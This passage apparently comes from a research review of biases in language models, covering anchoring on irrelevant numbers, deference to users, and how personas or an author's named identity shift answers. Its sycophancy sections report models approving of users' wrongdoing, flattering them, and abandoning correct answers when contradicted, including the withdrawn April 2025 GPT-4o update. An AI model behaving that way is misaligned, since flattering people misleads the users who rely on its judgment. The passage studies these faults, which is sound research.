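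Knowledge made an even larger difference in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026). The median index of gpt-oss-120b was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions, but between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities, such as facts about made-up commodities. Bose points out that the anchor was the only information available about the invented quantities, so using it as the estimate may have been rational.

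People usually fall between these extremes, because they often know something about a quantity without being sure of it. Bose uses a human baseline of about 0.49. On a test split evenly between known facts and invented quantities, gpt-oss-120b would average about 0.48, almost the same as the human baseline, even though it would not have behaved like a person on either half.

How far an anchor moves a model's estimate may depend on the model's confidence as well as its accuracy. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman, who found that models could resist an anchor when they were confident but wrong, and shifted toward it when they were right but unsure. A benchmark of obscure questions will therefore tend to show more anchoring than one of familiar questions, even for the same model.

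### Do models anchor more than people?

Newer models still anchor in some settings. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), the total of two dice changed the average sentence that a decision model called Jev gave for the same shoplifting offence. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that seven of eight models gave lower ratings when the prompt contained earlier scores, though part of the effect may have come from how the prompt described the task of revising a rating.

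Current models can differ greatly in how much a misleading number affects them. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) asked models to find the errors in a passage after giving them a misleading count of those errors. On the study's own sensitivity index, GPT-5.4 scored as high as 1.93 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 1.07, while Gemini 3.1 stayed at or below 0.12. Gemini tended to report too few errors whatever the prompt said, so its low score isn't clear evidence of resistance. An error count is also a claim about the passage, so it tests trust in the prompt more than the pull of an irrelevant number.

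It is uncertain whether reasoning reduces anchoring. The two reasoning models in SynAnchors had the lowest anchoring rates, but *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that longer reasoning did not reduce anchoring, although having the model restate every number in the prompt may have reduced it slightly. Across the models in that study, anchoring was the only bias that ran in the same direction as in people. The others ran in the opposite direction, except for one bias in one model.

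Anchoring is therefore common in models, but they haven't been shown to anchor much more than people do. By contrast, the yes-or-no wording of moral questions and the random suggestions in the basket game moved models much further than people on the same task. In the only anchoring comparison here that used the same questions for both, GPT-4 moved less than people did. Small models such as Qwen3-8B are the clearest candidates for anchoring more than people, but nobody has given people Jhang's version of the task. To find out whether current models do, researchers would need to give both groups the same numbers, describe them as random, and choose questions on which people and models are about equally unsure.

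## Do models defer to users more than people or the evidence would?

Models released up to 2025 approved of users' conduct more often than human advisers did. Several of these models also lost more confidence than the evidence justified when an adviser contradicted them. But in one test in September 2026, newer models assigned about the same blame in a moral conflict whether the user or a neutral narrator described it.

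### Agreement, approval and politeness

Suppose a user borrowed her sister's car without asking, and the two quarrelled over it. She tells a model that her own insurance covered the trip, which is false, and asks whether she did anything wrong. The model defers on a fact if it abandons its correct answer about the insurance because she disagrees. It affirms her conduct if it tells her she did nothing wrong. It can be polite, for instance by acknowledging that she was in a hurry, whatever it concludes about the insurance or about borrowing the car.

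*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) studies this last quality, which it calls conversational receptiveness, or using language that shows a willingness to engage thoughtfully with an opposing view. In the paper's example, a user likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be bad. A receptive model can say that it understands the appeal but that the poem has important flaws. A model that simply replies "I like the poem" is less receptive and more deferential.

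Common tests of sycophancy don't separate it from receptiveness. Isley and colleagues scored replies to posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used four existing indicators of sycophancy: validation, indirectness, acceptance of the user's framing, and positivity. Among replies that told the poster they were in the wrong, sycophancy scores had a correlation of 0.64 with receptiveness.

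The researchers then had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite human comments to be more receptive without changing the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose sharply. A high score on such a test may therefore mean only that a model gave an unfavorable verdict gently.

### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared how often models and people approve of what a user did. They gave 11 models 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions. The advice requests came with human replies from Reddit or professional advice columnists.

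For the advice requests and the harmful actions, GPT-4o labelled whether each reply explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's action. The main measure leaves out replies that did neither:

action endorsement rate = approving replies ÷ (approving replies + disapproving replies)

For the Reddit posts, the models had to answer with one of two verdicts, at fault or not at fault.

| Material | Human approval | Average model approval |
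|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| Posts whose author Reddit judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful actions | no human replies | 47% |

In one post, someone found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. The top human commenter replied that visitors were expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply was that the intention to clean up was commendable and the poster was not at fault.

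Cheng and colleagues report that, overall, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure appears to be the average of the 48-point gap on advice requests and the 51% and 47% in the other rows, rather than a relative increase. On advice requests, models approved more than twice as often as people did.

The models included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and several Llama and Mistral models, according to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). All have since been superseded.

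The advice requests provide the best human comparison, though most replies to them neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. The median model had only 885 replies that did so. As a share of all replies, approval was still more common from most models than from people, but less common from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The human replies were also public, mostly popular Reddit comments, and a friend giving advice in private might be kinder.

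The Reddit result is harder to interpret. The human rate is 0% because the researchers chose only posts with a guilty verdict, and a model answering at random would approve 50% of the time. The models' 51% approval rate could therefore reflect poor judgment as well as a tendency to side with the user. The rate was similar, at 56%, when models could reply freely.

Ordinary readers may also be more lenient than the forum. In an experiment by Isley and colleagues, people thought the poster was not in the wrong 27% of the time on posts where both the top comment and a model had said otherwise. But Cheng and colleagues report that their findings held when they used paid online workers' judgments as the baseline.

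### Would the model say the same about a stranger?

A model that often approves of what users did might be equally lenient about anyone, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show deference. To test for it, Isley and colleagues gave models each conflict twice, once as the user described it and once as a neutral third-person account, and compared how much the models blamed the user. A pair scored 1 if the neutral account drew more blame, 0 if it drew less, and 0.5 if the verdicts were the same. An average above 0.5 means the model goes easier on the user.

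GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, so they showed no sign of favouring the user. The older Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.56, so it favoured the user 12 percentage points more often than the reverse.

These scores don't show that newer models approve of bad behaviour less often than the ones Cheng and colleagues tested, since a model that excused everybody would also score 0.5. They also cover only the user's position in the conflict, so a user who argued back might still change the verdict.

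Isley and colleagues also found that asking a model to be kinder can change its verdict. Instructing the models to be more receptive raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. They largely avoided this by having the model write its reply, then revise it to be more receptive while keeping its original judgment. Both models became much more receptive, and their scores barely changed, at 0.48 and 0.50.

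### What approval does to users

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past over eight rounds of chat with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions either as justified and morally acceptable or as unjustified and morally unacceptable.

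The table shows how participants who received approval differed from those who received disapproval, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
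| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In an exploratory analysis of messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Participants trusted a reply more when they thought a human had written it, but neither the human label nor a warmer tone significantly changed the effect on their sense of being right or their willingness to make amends.

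The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people doubt themselves, rather than from approval making them overconfident. The real conflicts were also ambiguous by design, so some participants may have had little to apologise for. The results show that a model's verdict can influence how people see a conflict, but not that approval always made their judgment worse.

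Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model that gave them 6% to 9% more in two of the experiments, and were more willing to ask it for advice again. In open-ended comments, some called the approving model objective or fair.

People also prefer more receptive replies when the verdict stays the same. Isley and colleagues showed 200 participants pairs of replies that both said the poster was in the wrong. Rewriting a human comment to be more receptive raised its quality rating by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale, and by slightly more among participants who agreed with the verdict. Model-written replies gained only 0.13 points, possibly because they were already more receptive. So a developer may be able to make a model more likeable without making it agree with users more often.

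### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A preference for agreement can affect how developers train a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one case. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to limit the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

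OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes higher-rated responses more likely. The update added a rating based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

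OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it launched the update. It later said it would add one.

The withdrawn update doesn't explain the high approval rates that Cheng and colleagues found. They tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update, and other companies' models also approved of users often.

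### The effect of a bare opinion

Researchers can use factual questions to test whether a user's opinion moves a model away from the correct answer. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects and added a line such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong option. The models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

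The opinion's effect is smaller than 63.7 percentage points, because models sometimes choose the same wrong answer without seeing the opinion. A model guessing at random among four options would do so 25% of the time. All seven models were also small, with about seven billion parameters each, and some, including OPT and Pythia, were already old at the time. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would give in.

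The user's claimed expertise had little effect, with each model's agreement rate varying by no more than 4.4 points whether users introduced themselves as beginners or as experts such as professors. An ideal reasoner would normally give more weight to the expert's opinion. Wording had a larger effect, and models agreed more often with opinions phrased as "I believe" than as "They believe".

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The activity largely overlapped across levels of claimed expertise, which suggests that the models barely distinguished between them.

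### How far should contrary advice move a model?

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, avoided the problem of unknown reliability by stating an adviser's accuracy in the prompt. They asked a model which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then told it that another language model, with an accuracy between 50% and 100%, had chosen the same latitude or the other one. In a control condition, the prompt hid the adviser's answer. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could combine any answer with any accuracy.

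They measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options, adjusted to match how often it was right. They then compared the change in confidence with the change Bayes' rule requires.

Suppose a model is 75% confident in answer A, and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses B. If A is correct, such an adviser will choose B 30% of the time. If B is correct, it will do so 70% of the time. The model's confidence in A should therefore become:

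P(A given the advice) = 0.3 × 0.75 ÷ (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25) = 0.225 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 56%

Ideally, the model's confidence in A would fall by about 19 percentage points, and A would remain the better answer. If it fell 2.58 times as far, the average ratio for Gemma 3 12B, it would drop to about 27% and the model would switch to B. A fall that large would be right if the adviser were 89% accurate, but this adviser is only 70% accurate.

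If the adviser had agreed with A, confidence should have risen to 87.5%. After supporting advice, Gemma 3 12B's confidence rose only about 1.1 times as much as it should have, which would take it to about 89% in this example.

The first two columns of figures below compare each model's movement with the ideal when the prompt hid the model's first answer. The last column gives the model's final confidence in its first answer, relative to the ideal, when the prompt showed that answer and the advice opposed it.

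| Model | Movement after opposing advice | Movement after supporting advice | Final confidence with its answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.58 times ideal | 1.10 times ideal | 9 points too high |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.40 times ideal | 1.26 times ideal | 1 point too high |
| GPT-4o | 2.44 times ideal | 1.08 times ideal | 25 points too low |

Part of the difference between opposing and supporting advice arises because confidence can't exceed 100%. A model that is 75% confident can gain at most 25 points but can lose 75. This limit doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, though. In the example, a model that treated every 70%-accurate adviser as 89% accurate would rise to about 96% after supporting advice, which is 1.7 times the ideal change. On average, the three models moved much less than that.

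The last column matters most for ordinary chats, where a model's earlier answer stays in the conversation. Seeing its own answer made each model more confident in it, even without new evidence. For the Gemma models, this effect roughly offset the overreaction to contrary advice. GPT-4o still lost far too much confidence and changed its answer after opposing advice 84% of the time. When the researchers told Gemma 3 12B that another model had written the visible answer, it no longer held on to that answer.

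Even advice no better than a coin flip could change an answer. When Gemma 3 12B's first answer was hidden from it and an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50% disagreed, the model switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. It switched more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher, whereas the models in the study by Wang and colleagues hardly responded to claims of expertise.

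No people did this task, so the ratios can't show whether models overreact more than people do. The adviser was also presented as another model, not a user. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential, but they note that sycophancy alone would lead a model to overweight agreement as well as disagreement. A model might instead overreact to contradiction from any source. This possibility is relevant to experiments from October 2026 that vary the source of a claim.

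### Questions without a correct answer

Bayes' rule is difficult to apply to contested opinions, where there may be no correct answer and no known accuracy. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, propose a measure that needs neither. They add a phrase to a question that leans toward one answer, then replace it with a phrase that leans away from it. If the answer of interest is "yes", the score is:

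S = log₁₀ [(P(yes, leaning toward yes) + τ) ÷ (P(yes, leaning away from yes) + τ)]

The constant τ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. A model that answers "yes" to 60% of questions when the prompt leans toward yes, and to 30% when it leans away, scores about 0.30. A score of 0 means the prompt's leaning made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model gave the answer ten times as often when the prompt leaned toward it as when it leaned away. A negative score means the model tended to go against the user.

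Bhalla and Gligorić tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Large 3, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 4B on three tasks of 500 questions each. The table gives the highest and lowest average scores.

| Task | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a Reddit poster was in the wrong | Mistral Large 3, 0.52 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.13 |
| Choosing the better of two written answers | Mistral Large 3, 1.35 | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.25 |
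| Answering contested yes-or-no questions | Gemma 3 4B, 0.66 | Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.06 |

A score of 0.13 means a model gives the answer about 1.3 times as often, and a score of 1.35 means about 22 times as often. Scores generally rose when the user sounded more certain and were highest when the added phrase was a command. A command is closer to an instruction than to an opinion, so some of this effect may be ordinary obedience.

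The highest scores also exaggerate differences between models. With one strongly worded command, Mistral Large 3 scored 5.97, close to the maximum of 6, on choosing between written answers. It chose the first answer about 93% of the time when the prompt favoured it and never when the prompt opposed it. If it had chosen that answer once in 500 opposing prompts, the score would have fallen to about 2.7. Such extreme values can raise a model's average considerably.

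The score also depends on which answer the researchers track. In the 60% and 30% example, tracking "no" instead of "yes" would give 0.24 rather than 0.30. A difference in log-odds would be the same either way.

SWAY has no human baseline, and its standard for how models should respond is disputable. Bhalla and Gligorić treat a user's certainty without new content as social pressure that should have no effect. But an opinion given without reasons can still be evidence, like the port worker's warning. Their standard is therefore easier to defend for the contested questions than for choosing the better written answer, where a reader's view may be informative.

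They also tested two ways of reducing the effect on the contested questions. Telling models not to be sycophantic did not work reliably and made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. The other method gave models ten worked examples of a five-step procedure in which the model identifies what the user's phrase suggests, considers the answer under the opposite suggestion, reasons from general knowledge, states what it would answer without the phrase, and then decides.

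This procedure brought most scores close to zero. When the user sounded highly certain, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. Bhalla and Gligorić report that models still responded to genuine evidence. The procedure worked least well on Gemma 3 4B. Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to go against the user, and the procedure strengthened that tendency, giving it a score of −0.37 when the user sounded most certain. The user's opinion still sways a model that answers "no" because the user is sure the answer is "yes".

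## How far do persona and identity cues change a model's answers?

Persona and identity cues can move a model's stated opinions across much of a survey scale, but few studies show whether these shifts are too large. A user who tells a model to play a character is asking for different answers, so a large shift may be what they wanted. Shifts that nobody asked for are more clearly faults, as are portrayals that don't match the people they are meant to represent.

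### "You are a CFO" and "I am a CFO"

A model should respond in different ways to a role it is given, an identity the user claims and the name of a text's author. If it is told "You are a chief financial officer (CFO)", it should answer as a CFO would. If a user says "I am a CFO", that is background information, which may justify a more technical explanation but seldom a different opinion. An author's name should usually not change the model's judgment of an essay's content.

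*Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) compared roles given to the model with identities claimed by the user. The study asked 31 models 17 questions from a German government survey of environmental attitudes. Seven questions are about feelings, such as worry about the conditions left to future generations, and ten are about beliefs, such as whether growth has natural limits. Each model received separate scores from 0 to 10 for feelings and beliefs. Without any persona, 19 models scored above the average German respondent on both.

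The researchers then gave three of the models six professional roles, each worded both ways. They treated each pair of scores as a point on a graph and measured how far that point moved.

| Model | Average shift, "You are..." | Average shift, "I am..." | Average distance from real survey groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.03 | 1.63 | 1.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 2.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 | 2.25 |

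The shifts were mostly in the expected direction. Scores rose for an employee of an environmental organisation, fell for an economic liberal, and stayed closer to the model's usual scores for the CFO. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores shifted more when the user claimed the role than when the prompt assigned it.

Kunkel and colleagues treat the "I am" shifts as sycophancy, but the survey items are in the first person ("It worries me when..."), so a model that reads "I am a CFO" before rating them may be filling in the form on the user's behalf. In their own accuracy check, the researchers treated doing so as correct. They used "I am" prompts to describe five types of respondent from the German survey, from committed environmentalists to opponents of environmental policy, and counted a model as accurate if its scores came close to the real group's.

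The models' answers differed from the real groups' answers by about 2 points on average, which is roughly as much as the professional roles shifted the models' answers, or more. These figures don't show whether a portrayal was too extreme or too mild, so we can't tell from them whether the models exaggerate.

Kunkel and colleagues also report that GPT-5.2's typical shift was 1.7 times as large with "You are" as with "I am". Its average position across all roles differed by only 0.10 between the two wordings, because roles that raise the scores and roles that lower them cancel out in the average.

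### A hundred characters and thirty moral questions

A model's answers can change when it plays a character, and they can also vary when it plays the same character again. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) measured these two effects separately. It gave 15 models 100 persona descriptions and the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In each persona, each model rated every item ten times on a scale of 0 to 5, at a temperature of 0.1, which produced 30,000 answers per model.

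For each persona and question, the researchers calculated the mean of the ten ratings and their standard deviation. From these they derived two scores:

robustness R = 1 ÷ (average standard deviation within a persona, over all personas and questions)

susceptibility S = average over questions of (standard deviation of the persona means)

Suppose there were only one question, about respect for authority, and two personas. As a retired officer, the model answers 4 nine times and 5 once, for a mean of 4.1 and a standard deviation of 0.32. As a street artist, it answers 2 all ten times, for a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0. The average standard deviation is 0.16, so R is about 6.3. The two persona means are each 1.05 from their midpoint, so S is 1.05.

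Some real personas moved the ratings this much. The authority score, averaged across models, was 2.55 without a persona, 4.58 with one persona and 1.64 with another. The table shows six of the 15 models, and newer models have since replaced all of them.

| Model | Robustness (R) | Average standard deviation within a persona | Susceptibility (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.009 | 0.75 |
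| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

Susceptibility measures how much a model's answers depend on the persona, and robustness measures how consistently the model plays each one. The most susceptible model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was only 1.6 times as susceptible as the least, GPT-4o mini, while robustness varied about 33-fold. Across all 15 models, the two scores had almost no correlation (−0.03).

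The 33-fold range exaggerates how differently the models behave, because R divides by a very small number. DeepSeek V3's answers varied about as much as if one in ten were off by a point, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's as much as if one in 340 were. The range also depends on the temperature. Among the five OpenAI models for which Costa and colleagues could calculate robustness at different temperatures, the gaps widened as the temperature fell, and 0.1 is close to the minimum.

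By this measure, a model is robust if it gives the same answer when an identical prompt is repeated, which is a fairly easy test. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues shuffled the order of the items in personality questionnaires 250 times. Even at a temperature of zero, the answers that models with over 400 billion parameters gave to the same item had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 on a five-point scale. Costa and colleagues asked each question on its own, so their scores don't capture this kind of instability.

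Susceptibility has no human baseline because nobody gave the questionnaire to people who fit the 100 descriptions, so an S of 0.75 could be too high, too low or about right. A model asked to play a character should have some susceptibility, since a score of 0 would mean that the personas had no effect on its answers.

### Does pretraining set susceptibility?

Costa and colleagues infer that susceptibility comes mainly from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and robustness from post-training, which turns the model into an assistant. They infer this because model families differ sharply in robustness but not clearly in susceptibility. Companies pretrain on similar text, so a trait that all models share probably comes from pretraining, while a trait that differs between companies probably comes from post-training.

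The evidence for this is indirect. Family membership explained 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), but models from one family share a pretraining recipe and serving software as well as post-training. Family explained 54% of the variation in susceptibility, which wasn't statistically significant. With 15 models in six families, though, chance alone would produce about 36% on average, so the test was too weak to rule out a family effect. The study also included no base models, which have been through pretraining only.

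Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, compared seven open base models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with their post-trained versions. They changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how much the log-odds between two answers shifted. Across the seven pairs, the average effect after post-training ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times its size in the base model, so post-training can greatly change how strongly a persona affects a model's answers.

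But much of the pattern came from pretraining. Effects generally kept their direction after post-training, and multiplying all of a base model's effects by a single number accounted for 62% to 79% of the post-trained model's effects, measured by their squared size. Gender was one exception in OLMo-3. The first stage of post-training weakened its effect in all three tasks, though it strengthened effects in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task.

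So pretraining seems to supply most of the associations between types of people and answers, while post-training changes how strongly they affect the model's answers. But the two studies measure different things. Post-training can make a model more confident about everything, which enlarges every shift in log-odds without necessarily changing an average rating much. Giving the moral questionnaire to base models and their post-trained versions would test this more directly.

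### Steering views on human rights

The personas in the moral questionnaire were descriptions of people. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) instead used personas with a cause to argue for. They used GPT-4.1 to generate 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, such as free expression or education, and translated them into seven more languages. Eleven models responded in their own words, and GPT-4.1 also scored each response from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

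One system prompt told the model to act as "a staunch defender of individual rights and personal freedoms", another as a staunch defender of "government authority and social control", and both told it to put its cause above all else. In English, the average score differed by 3.10 points between the two prompts, out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B's score changed the most. Without a persona, it scored 2.27, among the models least willing to endorse restrictions, but as a defender of government authority it scored close to 5. A model's default answers therefore poorly predicted what it would endorse with a persona.

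On their own, these shifts aren't evidence of oversensitivity. A human debater assigned to defend government authority would presumably defend it too, and Samway and colleagues did not give any people the same assignment. Whether a model should accept the assignment depends on its developer's rules on role-play.

Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did not follow the prompt. Even when prompted to act as a defender of government authority, it averaged only 2.4 in English. But it was easier to steer in Romanian and Chinese, whereas the other models were on average easiest to steer in English. Samway and colleagues suggest that Claude's safety training, which they describe as extensive in English, may not carry over fully to other languages. Machine translation of the scenarios could also have contributed.

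This inconsistency is harder to defend than the size of the shifts. One can argue that a model should play an authoritarian when asked, or that it should refuse, but neither view justifies refusing in English and being more willing in Chinese.

### The same text under different names

Naming a statement's author doesn't instruct a model to change its answer, so the effects are easier to judge. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, from vaccination to Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions. The prompt named no author in one condition, and in the others it attributed the statement to a person, to someone from China, France or the United States, or to an AI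 model.

When the statements were shown without an author, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rating model and writing model. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The largest overall drop was about 6 points, in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. On politics and international relations, the drop was about 24 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14 for Grok 2 and 3 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points wasn't statistically significant.

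Those figures compare a Chinese author with no author, so part of each drop may come from adding any author. A better control is a statement attributed to "a person". Germani and Spitale describe one case in which DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". The model's reasoning included the point that a Chinese person could be expected to support the official position that Taiwan is part of China.

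That expectation has some basis, but the model was asked how far it agreed with the statement, and it seems to have rated whether the statement suited its supposed author instead. Attribution also sometimes raised agreement. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner and Mistral agreed about 1 point more with statements attributed to Chinese people, and slightly less with those attributed to Americans.

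The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports that most of the models also agreed slightly less with texts they took to be another AI's work. It recommends running an evaluation twice, with and without the source, and comparing the results.

The study has no human raters, but people show this bias too. Times Higher Education's *Chinese authors far less likely to be published in top journals* (2026) describes an analysis of 110,303 manuscripts submitted to two leading journals, in which researchers based in China and researchers in the West with Chinese-sounding names both fared worse. The two results can't be combined into a steering elasticity, because the manuscripts differed in content while the models rated identical text.

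### Do models exaggerate the differences between groups?

DeepSeek Reasoner's response to the Taiwan statement treats every Chinese person as holding the official view. If models generally do this, personas will make groups look more different than they are. For a persona cue, the natural human baseline is the real gap between the groups. The elasticity is the simulated gap divided by the real gap.

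Many studies report instead that simulated people differ too little from one another. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared simulated and real answers in four large datasets. Each simulated participant had a persona based on a real participant. For a typical question, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 0.63, 0.58 and 0.49 times the human figure in three datasets, and 0.99 times in the fourth, a survey about the 2016 US election.

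A model can exaggerate the gaps between groups even when its answers are less spread out overall than real people's. Suppose two equally large groups average 60 and 40 on a 100-point question, with a standard deviation of 25 within each group. If a model gives every member of the first group a 70 and every member of the second a 30, it doubles the gap, for an elasticity of 2. Yet the standard deviation of all its answers is 20, compared with 27 for the real people. Someone who measured only the overall spread would see that the simulated population is too uniform but miss that it is also too polarised.

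Zhou and colleagues compared simulated groups with American survey data, checking for each question which of two groups was more likely to give a certain answer. The models got the direction right only 57% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers split the human respondents into two halves, the halves agreed with each other 95% of the time. One therefore has to check that a model gets the direction of a gap right before asking whether it exaggerates the gap.

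Some evidence also suggests that raw answers are too extreme. In six of eight comparisons, the version of a model that responded more strongly to personas fitted the survey worse. Adjusting each version's temperature to match human answers removed nearly all of this disadvantage, which suggests the more responsive versions were mainly overconfident. But the adjustment makes every answer less extreme, so it doesn't isolate exaggerated differences between groups, and it can't correct differences that go in the wrong direction.

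The analysis of 70 survey experiments by Hewitt and colleagues, discussed earlier, offers a further hint. When models simulated the experiments, they overstated the effects on people. But these were effects of experimental treatments, and a model could overstate how much a message changes people's minds while getting the differences between groups right.

### Richer personas and flatter people

Giving simulated people fuller biographies can make them more alike. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) started with personas that specified only age and gender, then added details such as education, decision style and background. It compared the models' internal activity as they answered questions in character. In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance between personas was almost 60% smaller with the most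 detailed descriptions than with the simplest.

If two groups of people disagree strongly, the personas representing them should too. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found weak or even negative correlations between disagreement among personas and disagreement among people, such as −0.37 for GPT-4o on ratings of how appealing websites are. In a set of marketing tasks, personas with only an age and gender predicted people's behaviour with 61.8% accuracy, compared with 50.7% to 52.7% for detailed customer profiles.

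Dilution may be part of the explanation. When Zhou and colleagues placed a single trait inside a long profile, its effect on base models fell to between 2% and 10% of what it had been alone. Rounding errors could distort effects this small. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the drop came from the other details, the length of the prompt or the position of the trait.

More detail does help in some cases. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built personas of Dutch survey panel members from their answers before 2023 and tested them on the same people's later answers. They used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. On the panel's regular questions, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of people's answers with no personal information, 50.7% with background facts such as age and income, and 53.1% when the prompt also included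 a profile and the person's most relevant earlier answers. The overall distribution of answers also moved much closer to the human one.

Relevance probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Jia and colleagues selected earlier answers that resembled the question at hand, while Bhattacharyya and colleagues added general traits regardless of the question. Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within one dataset, where personas captured far more of what was distinctive about individuals on policy questions than on other questions, even though people's answers were about equally stable on both.

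Even detailed personas did little to help models predict how particular people would answer. In one of the datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, GPT-4.1 predicted 0.1% of the variation between people's answers to the same question with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with a full record of earlier surveys. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. No model could reach 100%, because people don't always repeat their answers. In a related dataset where participants answered twice, about 61% of the variation was stable.

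In all four datasets, predicting that every participant would give the average human answer to each question was more accurate than using the model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The comparison is somewhat unfair because calculating the average requires other participants' answers, which the model didn't have.

Making simulated people more varied doesn't solve this either. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 trained on human answers. After training, the spread of answers to a typical question rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model captured less than half as much of how individuals differed on particular questions as it had before.

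### When the model stays an assistant
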